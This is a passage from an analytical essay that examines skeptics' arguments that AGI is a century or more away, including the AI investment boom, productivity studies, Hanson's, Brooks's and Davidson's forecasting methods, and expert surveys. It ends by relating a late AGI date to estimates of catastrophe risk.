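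But a record of premature forecasts does not show how late the right date is. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was too short by a factor of four. If an insider who now expects AGI in five years is wrong by the same factor, AGI will arrive in twenty. One forecast is a poor basis for a correction, but even multiplying by four puts AGI far less than a century away.

Brooks makes a useful distinction in his 2026 scorecard between the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the whole economy. He thinks many people wrongly assume that all four are the same. He has in mind enthusiasts, who see a research result and expect the economy to change next year. The total skeptic makes the same mistake by expecting research to stop because the hype has stopped.

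### Gartner's hype cycle

People who expect the boom to fade often point to the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. Its vertical axis measures expectations. According to Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), a technology passes through five stages, usually in three to five years:

1. **Innovation Trigger.** A breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations.** Use grows, but there is more hype than proof.
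3. **Trough of Disillusionment.** Excitement wears off as early users report poor performance and low returns.
4. **Slope of Enlightenment.** Early users begin to see benefits, and others learn how to adapt the technology to their work.
5. **Plateau of Productivity.** The technology becomes mainstream.

Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in 2023, as Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype* recounts. By 2025 generative AI was in the trough, BigDATAwire (2025) reported, while Gartner (2025) placed AI agents at the peak. In its forecast for 2026, Gartner still placed generative AI in the trough but expected worldwide spending on AI to rise by 49.5% that year, to $2.7 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. A technology's sales can evidently grow quickly while it is in the trough, because the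 curve tracks expectations rather than purchases.

The curve also appeals to AI's promoters, because it shows a recovery after the trough. Studies of real technologies give neither side much support. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) found that Gartner's own databases did not consistently fit the pattern. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) tracked technologies through decades of Gartner's charts and found that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Cloud computing and solar power became common without a bust, while home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes never regained their early popularity. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover.

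Gartner accepts that some technologies never recover from the trough of disillusionment. Its *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says only that a technology "might actually reach" the plateau. Taken at face value, the estimated average recovery rate gives generative AI a 40% chance of recovery. But that average includes technologies as different from AI as home 3D printers, and few of the others had sales close to AI's while they were in the trough. It also depends on Gartner's judgement of where each technology sits on the curve. The average would therefore be an odd basis for a forecast of AGI.

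### Spending, revenue and debt

The financial figures are much better evidence for the skeptic than the curve is. *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan more than $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. Together with Oracle, they have borrowed $326 billion this year, three times last year's total. The bond investor PIMCO estimates that capital spending will use up about 94% of the large cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, compared with 40% in 2023. Alphabet, long one of the world's most profitable companies, spent $9.1 billion more in the third quarter than its operations brought in.

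In *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, Peck (2026) cites an estimate that AI infrastructure will cost $10.3 trillion through 2032, or 3.6% of US GDP a year. That is a larger share than railways, highways or electrification took. She also reports that the Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what the largest builders have spent since 2024 and what they have earned from AI.

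In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) found that their estimates closely agreed with others. By 2030 the companies need $2.4 to $3.0 trillion a year in additional AI revenue, five to six times what they make now. That means growing about 50% to 57% a year for four years. Small companies often grow that fast, but it would be very hard for an industry that already takes in hundreds of billions of dollars.

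Of the two leading developers, OpenAI has the heavier operating losses. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of its reported $104 billion net loss for those nine months was an accounting charge that grew because the company became more valuable. Global Rift puts Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 at $693 million. Fakti.bg puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at about $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

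Investors worry most about how much money AI companies have promised to spend. Global Rift reports commitments of about $895 billion at Anthropic and $1.4 trillion at OpenAI. Much of Anthropic's total is in contracts it cannot cancel, and nearly a quarter of its revenue comes from two customers. *The AI boom is showing signs of a bubble*, by the technology entrepreneur Au, notes that Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed from about 145% in one quarter to 45% in the next. At 45% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, but a further slowdown would make the commitments hard to meet.

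Some of the money also circulates between the same companies. Nvidia sells chips to the cloud company CoreWeave, owns part of it, and has agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. Some CoreWeave bonds yielded around 15% in October, a sign that lenders doubted they would get their money back. Even the profits of the largest companies depend partly on the boom. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that about $28.7 billion of Alphabet's $62.6 billion profit in one quarter of 2026 came from revaluing its stakes in private AI companies, mainly Anthropic. Alphabet would record losses on those stakes if their values fell.

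Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, written after a sharp fall in AI stocks in autumn 2026, argues that AI is too cheap for its developers to earn trillions. At one Chinese model's prices, 75 twenty-page papers cost 47 cents in total. The essay goes too far in saying that almost nobody needs the most advanced models, since customers pay Anthropic billions of dollars a month. Cheap rivals are still a serious threat to profits, but they are a poor reason to think that AI does not work, because they threaten profits only if they do the job well enough.

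### Use and productivity

More businesses now use AI, but many use it lightly. The Economist reported in 2024 that 5.1% of US companies used AI to produce goods and services. The Week's *The AI bubble* puts overall use at 25% of US businesses in October 2026, up from 13% a year earlier. The measures differ slightly, so the comparison with 2024 is rough. Gartner (2026) reports that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, and expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. A separate Gartner survey found that 22% had spread AI across several business units or put it at the centre of their work.

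Gary Marcus argues that AI has raised American GDP mainly through companies' heavy spending on it, not by making workers more productive. In an early 2026 interview with Asia Business Daily, he said AI can even lower productivity through "work slop", output so full of errors that people lose time correcting it.

Skeptics found support for this view in a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI. With so few programmers, the result was imprecise, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

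METR began a larger follow-up later that year and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. METR also warned that its sample had become biased, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial underestimated the benefit.

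The first trial is therefore fair evidence that early 2025 tools slowed down experts on familiar code, but poor evidence about later tools. Its most lasting lesson may be that the programmers misjudged how the tools affected their speed. Surveys of workers about how much time AI saves them, or of managers about whether it is worth the money, are likely to contain similar errors.

Less experienced workers gained more in other settings. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners improved much more, while the most skilled agents hardly improved. This fits METR's first result, since the programmers in that trial had little to learn about their own projects.

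Marcus also cites a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, which found that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return on generative AI, despite tens of billions of dollars in corporate investment. The researchers used a small, non-random sample. They reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 managers at industry conferences.

The 95% figure also counts organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. About 60% of the organisations had considered AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had tried one in a pilot, and 5% had put one into regular use with a measurable benefit. About one in four of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. General chatbots did better. About 40% of organisations reported that they had deployed one, and in many companies employees used their own accounts without telling anyone. Such use may save a worker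 an hour without appearing in the company's financial results. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends similar tools. The report is reasonable evidence that many corporate AI projects in 2025 went badly, but the exact figure deserves little trust.

### After the dot-com crash

Marcus compares the AI boom with the dot-com bubble, when, he says, investors were right about the technology but wrong about the timing. This comparison alone does not support total skepticism, because calling AI a bubble can mean that share prices will fall, that research will slow down, or that the technology will not work. After 2000, internet share prices fell, but the technology worked.

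The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%. The Economist counts 135 large internet companies that failed.

Some research slowed too. The telecommunications company Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, cut most of its workforce over the following years. But the internet worked as well as before, and its users grew from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Telecoms companies had spent billions on fibre-optic cables, and after the original investors lost their money, others used those cables to build the modern internet.

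The equipment left behind by an AI crash would be less useful. Peck notes that cables last for decades, whereas AI chips lose their value after around five years. But trained models and published methods do not wear out, and bankrupt data centres would sell computing time cheaply. Developers that depend on outside money, such as OpenAI, would have to train fewer large models. Alphabet and Microsoft could keep developing AI, though more slowly, with the income from their other businesses.

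The best case that a crash would also be evidence about AGI comes from a 2025 post about the AI bubble on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement devotes much of its money to AI safety. The post argues in the comments that investors expect ordinary products, such as customer-service chatbots and help with spreadsheets, and are not paying for AGI. If AI cannot make money even from these, the argument goes, it is surely nowhere near doing everything. The post compares this with chess. A computer that plays badly is probably far from AGI, though one that plays well may be too.

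That reasoning is sound if the products fail because they don't work, but not if competition drives prices down, interest rates rise, or companies build too many data centres. AI usage would help distinguish these cases. If customers cancel because the tools make too many mistakes, usage should fall along with revenue, but if cheap rivals cause the crash, usage should keep growing while revenue disappoints. Cummings, one of the economists who call AI a bubble, told Peck that he expects trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but too late for many of today's investors.

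### How many years a winter would add

A rough calculation shows how far a new winter could push back AGI. Suppose that it lasts w years and that research runs at a fraction r of its normal speed. Then

delay = w × (1 − r)

Historians usually date the first winter from 1974 to 1980, and many date the second from 1987 to 2000, so they lasted about 6 and 13 years. Nobody has measured r for either, but it was above zero, because researchers did a lot of useful work in those years.

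| Scenario | Length (w) | Speed of research (r) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the first winter, at half speed | 6 years | 50% | 3 years |
| As long as the second winter, at a quarter speed | 13 years | 25% | about 10 years |
| No progress at all for two decades | 20 years | 0% | 20 years |
| What a century's delay would take at half speed | 200 years | 50% | 100 years |

Someone who expects AGI in 2035 would therefore move the date to between 2038 and 2055. If the chance of a winter is 75%, as the simple induction suggests, and a winter delays AGI by ten years, the average delay is 7.5 years.

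These scenarios may even be too harsh for a purely financial crash. If the four largest spenders cut their capital spending by 80%, they would still spend about $148 billion a year, roughly what they spent in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out. Computing would probably also be cheaper when investors returned, so researchers could make up some of the lost time.

The calculation would be too optimistic if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had. A winter would then drive away some of the people who might have found it, and no formula can predict how long the search would take. But the missing idea would then cause most of the delay, and the skeptic would need a separate reason to think finding it will take a hundred years.

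## How skeptics arrive at a century or more

Skeptics and forecasters have reached very late dates for AGI in five main ways. They have measured how far research has come, compared AGI with an easier problem, counted the years of failure, multiplied the probabilities of the remaining steps, and tried to prove that AGI is impossible.

### Five percent in twenty years

Robin Hanson worked in AI for about nine years before he became an economist. After a conference in 2012, Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that in 20 years the field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability. The few other veterans he asked there roughly agreed, and they had seen no noticeable acceleration. He then divided the time by the fraction:

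total time = years worked / fraction covered

If 20 years of progress covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI, the full distance would take 400 years, with 380 remaining; if it covered 10%, the total would be 200 years, with 180 remaining. Hanson concluded that, at the current rate, there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

Over the next five years Hanson put the question to more researchers, and their answers varied widely. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists 5% for analogical reasoning, 20% for language processing and less than 1% for robotic grasping. In constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, computers had passed people two decades earlier. Hanson asked about each field as people had defined it 20 years before, so that nobody could redefine it to favor the parts that had gone well. This precaution was sensible, but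 the sample was haphazard. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research, described it as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress".

The calculation also assumes that the rate never changes. If it doubles every D years, the remaining time is

T = D × log₂(1 + R × ln 2 / (r × D))

where R is the share of the distance still to cover and r is the present rate per year. Someone who has covered 5% in 20 years has an average rate of 0.25% a year and 95% left. If the rate doubles every 20 years from now on, the remaining 380 years shrink to about 76. If it doubles every decade, they shrink to about 48.

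Savings work the same way. At 10% interest, $1,000 grows to $100,000 in about 48 years and to $1 million in about 72. After 48 years, a saver who assumed the balance would keep growing by its past average amount each year would expect to wait another 435 years for the million, instead of 24. AI research is similar in at least one respect, because the computing power available to it grew about a thousandfold in two decades. Another 380 years of such growth would multiply that computing power by 10⁵⁷, far more than any physical computer could supply. A skeptic can reply that computing power is not what researchers lack, but past progress depended on growth in computing power, so its rate would then be a poor guide too.

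A larger survey that used Hanson's method gave a much earlier date. In 2016, machine-learning researchers estimated how far their subfields had come since they entered them, and 67% said progress was accelerating. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolated linearly from each of 107 answers and found a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The same calculation on Hanson's answers gives 372 years.

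Experience explains part of the gap. Researchers with less than ten years in their subfield gave answers that implied 24 years, while those with at least 20 years gave answers that implied 142. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so researchers with long careers average it with slower years, or that newcomers may overrate the progress they have just seen. The more experienced group had only eight people, too few to settle the matter.

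*The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success, from recognising images to passing the bar exam, shows people more of what human-level ability involves, so the goal seems to move further away. This supports the skeptic, because the researchers who said 5% may have overestimated progress. But if the goal keeps moving, 5% is not a share of any fixed distance, and dividing by it cannot give a date.

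### Hanson's date of 2150

Hanson's later median of about 2150 rests partly on shares of world income, which are easier to measure. Hanson wrote that far more income goes to people than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI. AI's share had long been tiny and was rising very slowly, and he thought the time to worry about displacement would be when that share was high. He described his uncertainty as wide but was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and he offered to bet on it.

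AI's share of world output is still tiny. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly a tenth of one percent of the total. That share would have to double about nine times to reach half of world output, which would take 90 years at one doubling a decade but nine years at one a year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was already seven times its total for 2025. Growth that fast cannot last long, but AI's share is no longer rising very slowly, as half of Hanson's argument said it was.

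In 2019, Hanson gave AI Impacts a separate argument against AGI arriving surprisingly early. Suppose AGI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, it has about a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. If it depends on a hundred small advances that take two years each on average, the total will usually fall within a few decades of 200 years, and arrival within 20 is practically impossible. Hanson thinks progress looks more like the hundred advances. He points out that a few famous papers account for only a small part of all citations, and that the speed of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly for as long as people kept records.

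This reasoning narrows the spread around the average but does not show that the average is right. If nobody knows whether twenty advances remain or two hundred, the timeline is as uncertain as before. Hanson answers that experienced researchers can tell that the field is not nearly there, so the argument again depends on the estimates of 5% and 10%.

Those estimates can now be partly tested. Claire Cardie's 2013 answer of 20% for language processing implies human-level performance in about 2093. Progress in a straight line from 20% would have put the field at only 33% by now, 13 years later, and language models have come much further than that. A skeptic may still deny that they have reached human level, because they misread what people want and invent facts.

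### A problem easier than AGI

Rodney Brooks starts from self-driving cars. In 2019 Brooks argued that a machine with human-level intelligence could certainly drive, while a machine that can drive need not be able to do anything else. AGI therefore cannot come before self-driving:

date of AGI ≥ date of self-driving cars

For the second date he relied on Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who expected driverless cars to join ordinary traffic gradually over 30 to 50 years. That puts self-driving between 2049 and 2069, and AGI later still. Brooks's own date was 2300, two centuries after the 2099 average of the 18 people in futurist Martin Ford's survey.

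The inequality supports only the years from 2049 to 2069. The other 230 or so years come from Brooks's opinion that driving is a "very low bound" on general intelligence, and nothing in his argument turns that opinion into a number of years.

Even the lower bound is open to question. A reader of Brooks cited other interviews in which Urmson expected small driverless services within five years, followed by 30 to 50 years of gradual spread. Brooks answered that Urmson meant cars able to drive anywhere without help. If the reader was right, Brooks mistook a date for widespread use for the date of the ability itself, confusing two of the speeds that he tells others to keep separate.

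Driverless taxis have since arrived in a limited form. Brooks reports that by August 2026 the Google-owned company Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. He does not accept that they drive themselves in the way everyone once promised. Remote staff send instructions when a car cannot handle a situation, and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in December 2025, Brooks says, many of the cars stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for human confirmation, and the backlog of requests helped to block junctions across the city. In May 2026, according to Brooks, Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents. He can fairly say that nobody has built the car he had in mind, but these failures do not show that it is another 23 to 43 years away.

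The inequality also works in reverse, so anyone with good evidence that AGI will arrive in 2040 has equally good evidence that machines will be able to drive by then. Extrapolating from the current progress of specialised driving systems cannot rule this out, because a more general system might learn to drive sooner.

### Wings and rockets

Brooks gives another reason for a late date in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, which compares today's AI with aeroplanes and human-level intelligence with the Moon. Aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel, and he expects AI to matter as much. But a better aeroplane will never reach the Moon, and he thinks a hundred years of improvements to the basic design of today's AI would not reach human level either. He thinks somebody has to invent the equivalent of the rocket. In an interview quoted in *best thing i read this week* (2025), he compared the field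 to Isaac Newton's alchemy, which failed because turning one metal into another takes nuclear physics and nobody yet knew that atoms had nuclei. He said AGI "could be 300 years away".

Brooks admits that he held the belief first and found the analogy afterwards. He also says nobody knows how strong the gravity is, meaning how hard the missing invention will be. That uncertainty justifies a wide range of dates, including early ones. The history of flight is also less discouraging than he needs it to be. Astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and engineers had developed rockets alongside aeroplanes, without waiting for aeroplanes to reach their limits.

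### Seventy years without AGI

When a reader suggested in August 2026 that new technologies now spread faster than they used to, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), bases a calculation on a similar refusal to treat the present as special. Davidson imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much work went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. He worked out what chance this person should give to AGI by a particular date.

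Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 75% chance of another AI collapse after two booms that both collapsed, is also a starting point for forecasting AGI. After 64 years without success, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule assumes an even chance of success in the first year, so it would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of finishing within a decade, odds that ambitious projects almost never have.

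Davidson therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In the version he prefers, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(N + n) after n years of failure. To find the chance of AGI within the next m years, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure together. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

P = 1 − (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1)

His central choice is N = 300. By 2026, 70 years had passed without AGI, and 74 more remain until 2100, so the chance of AGI by then is 1 − 369/443, or about 17%. Laplace's starting point of 1 in 2 gives 1 − 71/145, or about 51%.

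| Chance in the first year | Chance per year after 70 failures | AGI by 2100 | Year when the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 72 | 51% | 2097 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 30% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 17% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 6% | 3095 |

A skeptic can thus get a median of 2395 from a respectable method. But nearly all of the pessimism comes from the starting assumption of a 1 in 300 chance per year, which the seventy years of failure lower only to 1 in 370. Davidson also concludes that the failure so far is weak evidence, and that a very low estimate for 2036 has to come from a belief that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

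He based the figure of 1 in 300 on comparisons with other technologies and called his arguments for it "fairly weak". One comparison used 11 ambitious scientific and technical projects, which took a median of 75 years. A first-year chance of 1 in 76 would match that median and give AGI a 34% chance by 2100.

Counting years also treats 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, as equal to 2026. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he measured effort by the number of researchers, and to 15% when he used computing power, since both were growing fast. His overall figures, which mix these versions and include a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

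The method at least shows how much a forecast depends on its starting assumption, though one participant in the discussion of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called it useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was or give it a sensible probability. Davidson himself points out a more serious limitation, which is that the calculation leaves out all evidence of how close AGI is and how quickly research is approaching it. He meant the result as a starting point, which people would then adjust in the light of what AI can do. Anyone who stops there in 2026 is ignoring available evidence that bears directly on the forecast.

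### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached a far lower number by listing the steps that must all succeed. They set a demanding target, requiring that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that companies have deployed it on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

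| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
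| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.4%. The lowest of them, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They also estimate that chips are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and will improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. Chips would then still be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient, and software could make up the difference only if AGI needs far less computation than a brain.

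A long chain of required steps tends to have a low combined probability. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 60% give 0.6%. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If the true chance of failure at each step is half what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose, their estimate rises from 0.4% to 12%.

A chain can also mislead by leaving out other routes to the same result, or by treating connected steps as independent. For instance, if the world already had cheap AI that learned faster than people, that AI could help design the robots and the chip factories, making these later steps more likely than they look today.

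Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise both objections themselves and concede that a framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover most routes, and that they allowed for connections between steps by assuming much faster construction of factories and power plants than they would otherwise expect. Some connections lower the odds, because governments that see AGI coming may regulate it or go to war over it. This is a good answer to the charge that they forgot the connections, but the size of each adjustment is still a guess, and they were pessimistic about how much AI would speed up the development of better chips.

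Their result is of limited use to the total skeptic even if every number is right. Suppose someone is certain that by 2043 AI will learn faster than people and do their thinking for under $25 an hour. The first three steps would then each have a probability of 100%, but the remaining steps, which include robots, factories and politics, would still bring the product down to 10%. A machine that could do nearly all cognitive work but ran in too few data centres would count as AGI in this report but as a failure in the table.

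The chain also covers only one deadline, 2043. A war that prevents AGI from arriving by then may only delay it to 2050, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect much higher odds after 2043. Sanders worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and both agree that AGI is likely eventually and dangerous enough to worry about now.

### Attempts to prove that AGI is impossible

A proof that human-level AI is impossible would remove the need to estimate when it will arrive. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered such a proof for machines that learn from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect samples of human behaviour at will and wants a method that turns them into a program of limited size. The program only has to do something a person might do in the same situation slightly more often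 than random behaviour would.

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable, on standard assumptions in the theory of computation. The time it takes grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic computer could finish it. Their proof shows that anyone who could solve Ingenia's problem efficiently could do the same for other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. They conclude that the AI systems companies build in the near future will be decoys that only look like human minds.

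The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in the same year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method succeeds on every possible pattern of situations and responses, including patterns with nothing to learn. Human behaviour is one highly structured pattern, and learning systems have built-in tendencies that may suit it. Similarly, finding the shortest delivery route through many addresses is intractable in general, but software finds good routes on real maps.

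Language models also give a practical reason to think that the proof does not apply to the human case. They produce sentences a person might have written far more often than picking letters at random would, which is what Ingenia's program has to do for written language. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that text is a small part of human behaviour and that the imitation breaks down elsewhere. They may be right, but the theorem does not show where the imitation would fail.

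The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a broader claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), which would rule out AGI by any method. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body, and that such systems keep changing in ways no mathematical model can capture well enough to reproduce them. They conclude that no computer will ever have human-level intelligence, because computers can only run mathematical models.

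Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can write equations that predict a person's next thought. But this rules out human-level AI only if a machine has to reproduce the human system to match what it achieves. Aeroplanes fly without modelling a bird's muscles, and chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling a grandmaster's brain. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* also argues that machines will not master human language. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book, and although Landgrebe and Smith can deny that chatbots have mastered anything, millions of people now hold long conversations with them on subjects nobody chose in advance.

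A forecaster who finds such arguments plausible should lower the odds in proportion. If q is the probability that AGI is impossible, then

P(AGI by 2100) = (1 − q) × P(AGI by 2100 if it is possible)

In Davidson's more pessimistic scenario, q is 20%, which would reduce a 50% chance to 40%. Reducing that 50% to below 1% would require q to exceed 98%, and an argument with a disputed step cannot justify that much confidence.

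### What researchers say when asked for a date

One large survey seems to support a date about a century away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports forecasts collected in autumn 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116.

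The two questions describe nearly the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks, and both told people to consider what would be feasible and ignore how quickly anyone would adopt it. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers are 69 years apart, but they suggest several reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. People may also have considered physical work only when picturing whole jobs, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

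Smaller changes in wording also changed the estimates. Researchers asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave answers that averaged 17 years away. Those asked for the probability in particular years gave answers that implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

Hanson had noticed a similar inconsistency in earlier surveys and told AI Impacts in 2019 that it was a reason to distrust forecasts of 40 or 50 years. In his view, people are overconfident and overlook messy details when they think about a distant event in the abstract. That would favour 2116, the answer people gave after considering actual jobs. But a skeptic who quotes only 2116, like an enthusiast who quotes only 2047, is choosing one of two answers to almost the same question. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* combines the two answers and recommends reporting a range,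 with a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

These forecasts are also from 2023, and several have already proved too slow. Researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. In 2022 a similar group expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and code, so forecasts for other fields may not be off by as much. The 2023 forecasts put wiring a new house 17 years away, and robots are still poor at such work.

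The expected dates can also change sharply after news. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by only one year. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out, it became 13 years earlier. The forecasts for mathematics and code suggest that even this change was too small, though a skeptic could call it a reaction to hype.

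Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent panel's answers to a more precise question, collected in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. It asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, most of them would agree that such a system existed. It then asked in which year they would agree, if they ever did.

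The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave 80% and 2047. The experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), but people often drop the condition and quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, or 60% overall, so the overall chance reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s.

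The panel may have been too cautious about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, but only slightly.

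The panel's answers still imply about a 20% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never, so Brooks and Hanson hold a minority view that the experts do not dismiss. But the total skeptic's argument works only if that chance is close to 100%.

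## What a late date implies for the probability of catastrophe

The total skeptic concludes that if Brooks and Hanson are right and AGI is probably a century or more away, p(doom) must be close to zero. How close it is depends on how likely AGI is to arrive in each year and on what happens if it does.

For any period that ends in year T,

P(doom by T) = P(AGI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given AGI by T) + P(catastrophe by T without AGI)

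The first factor comes from a timeline. The second is the chance that AGI, once it exists, leads to an existential catastrophe in the time left before T. The last term covers risk pathways that don't require AGI. A late date for AGI shrinks the first factor but not the last term, which grows over time. If the risk from these pathways were only 1 in 100,000 a year, it would add up to about 0.07% by 2100, seven times the 0.01% that LeCun gave as an upper limit.

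### A median of a hundred years

A median of 100 years means that AGI is as likely as not to arrive before 2126. People easily hear it as "not for a hundred years", but half of the probability lies before that date. The simplest way to spread it is to give every year the same chance:

P(AGI within t years) = 1 − 2^(−t/100)

The chance is then about 0.7% per year, which comes to about 7% within ten years and 40% by 2100, 74 years away.

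An illustrative value for the second factor is 10%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) collects several estimates of about that size. Experts in a 2014 survey gave human-level AI an average 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome in a later survey was 5%. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI this century at about 10%. With 10%, p(doom) by 2100 is 40% × 10%, or about 4%, excluding the other pathways. Someone who finds 10% far too high can use 1% and get 0.4%.

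For the overall probability of catastrophe to be 0.01%, the chance of catastrophe given AGI would have to be about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. A late date for AGI doesn't justify a number that small.

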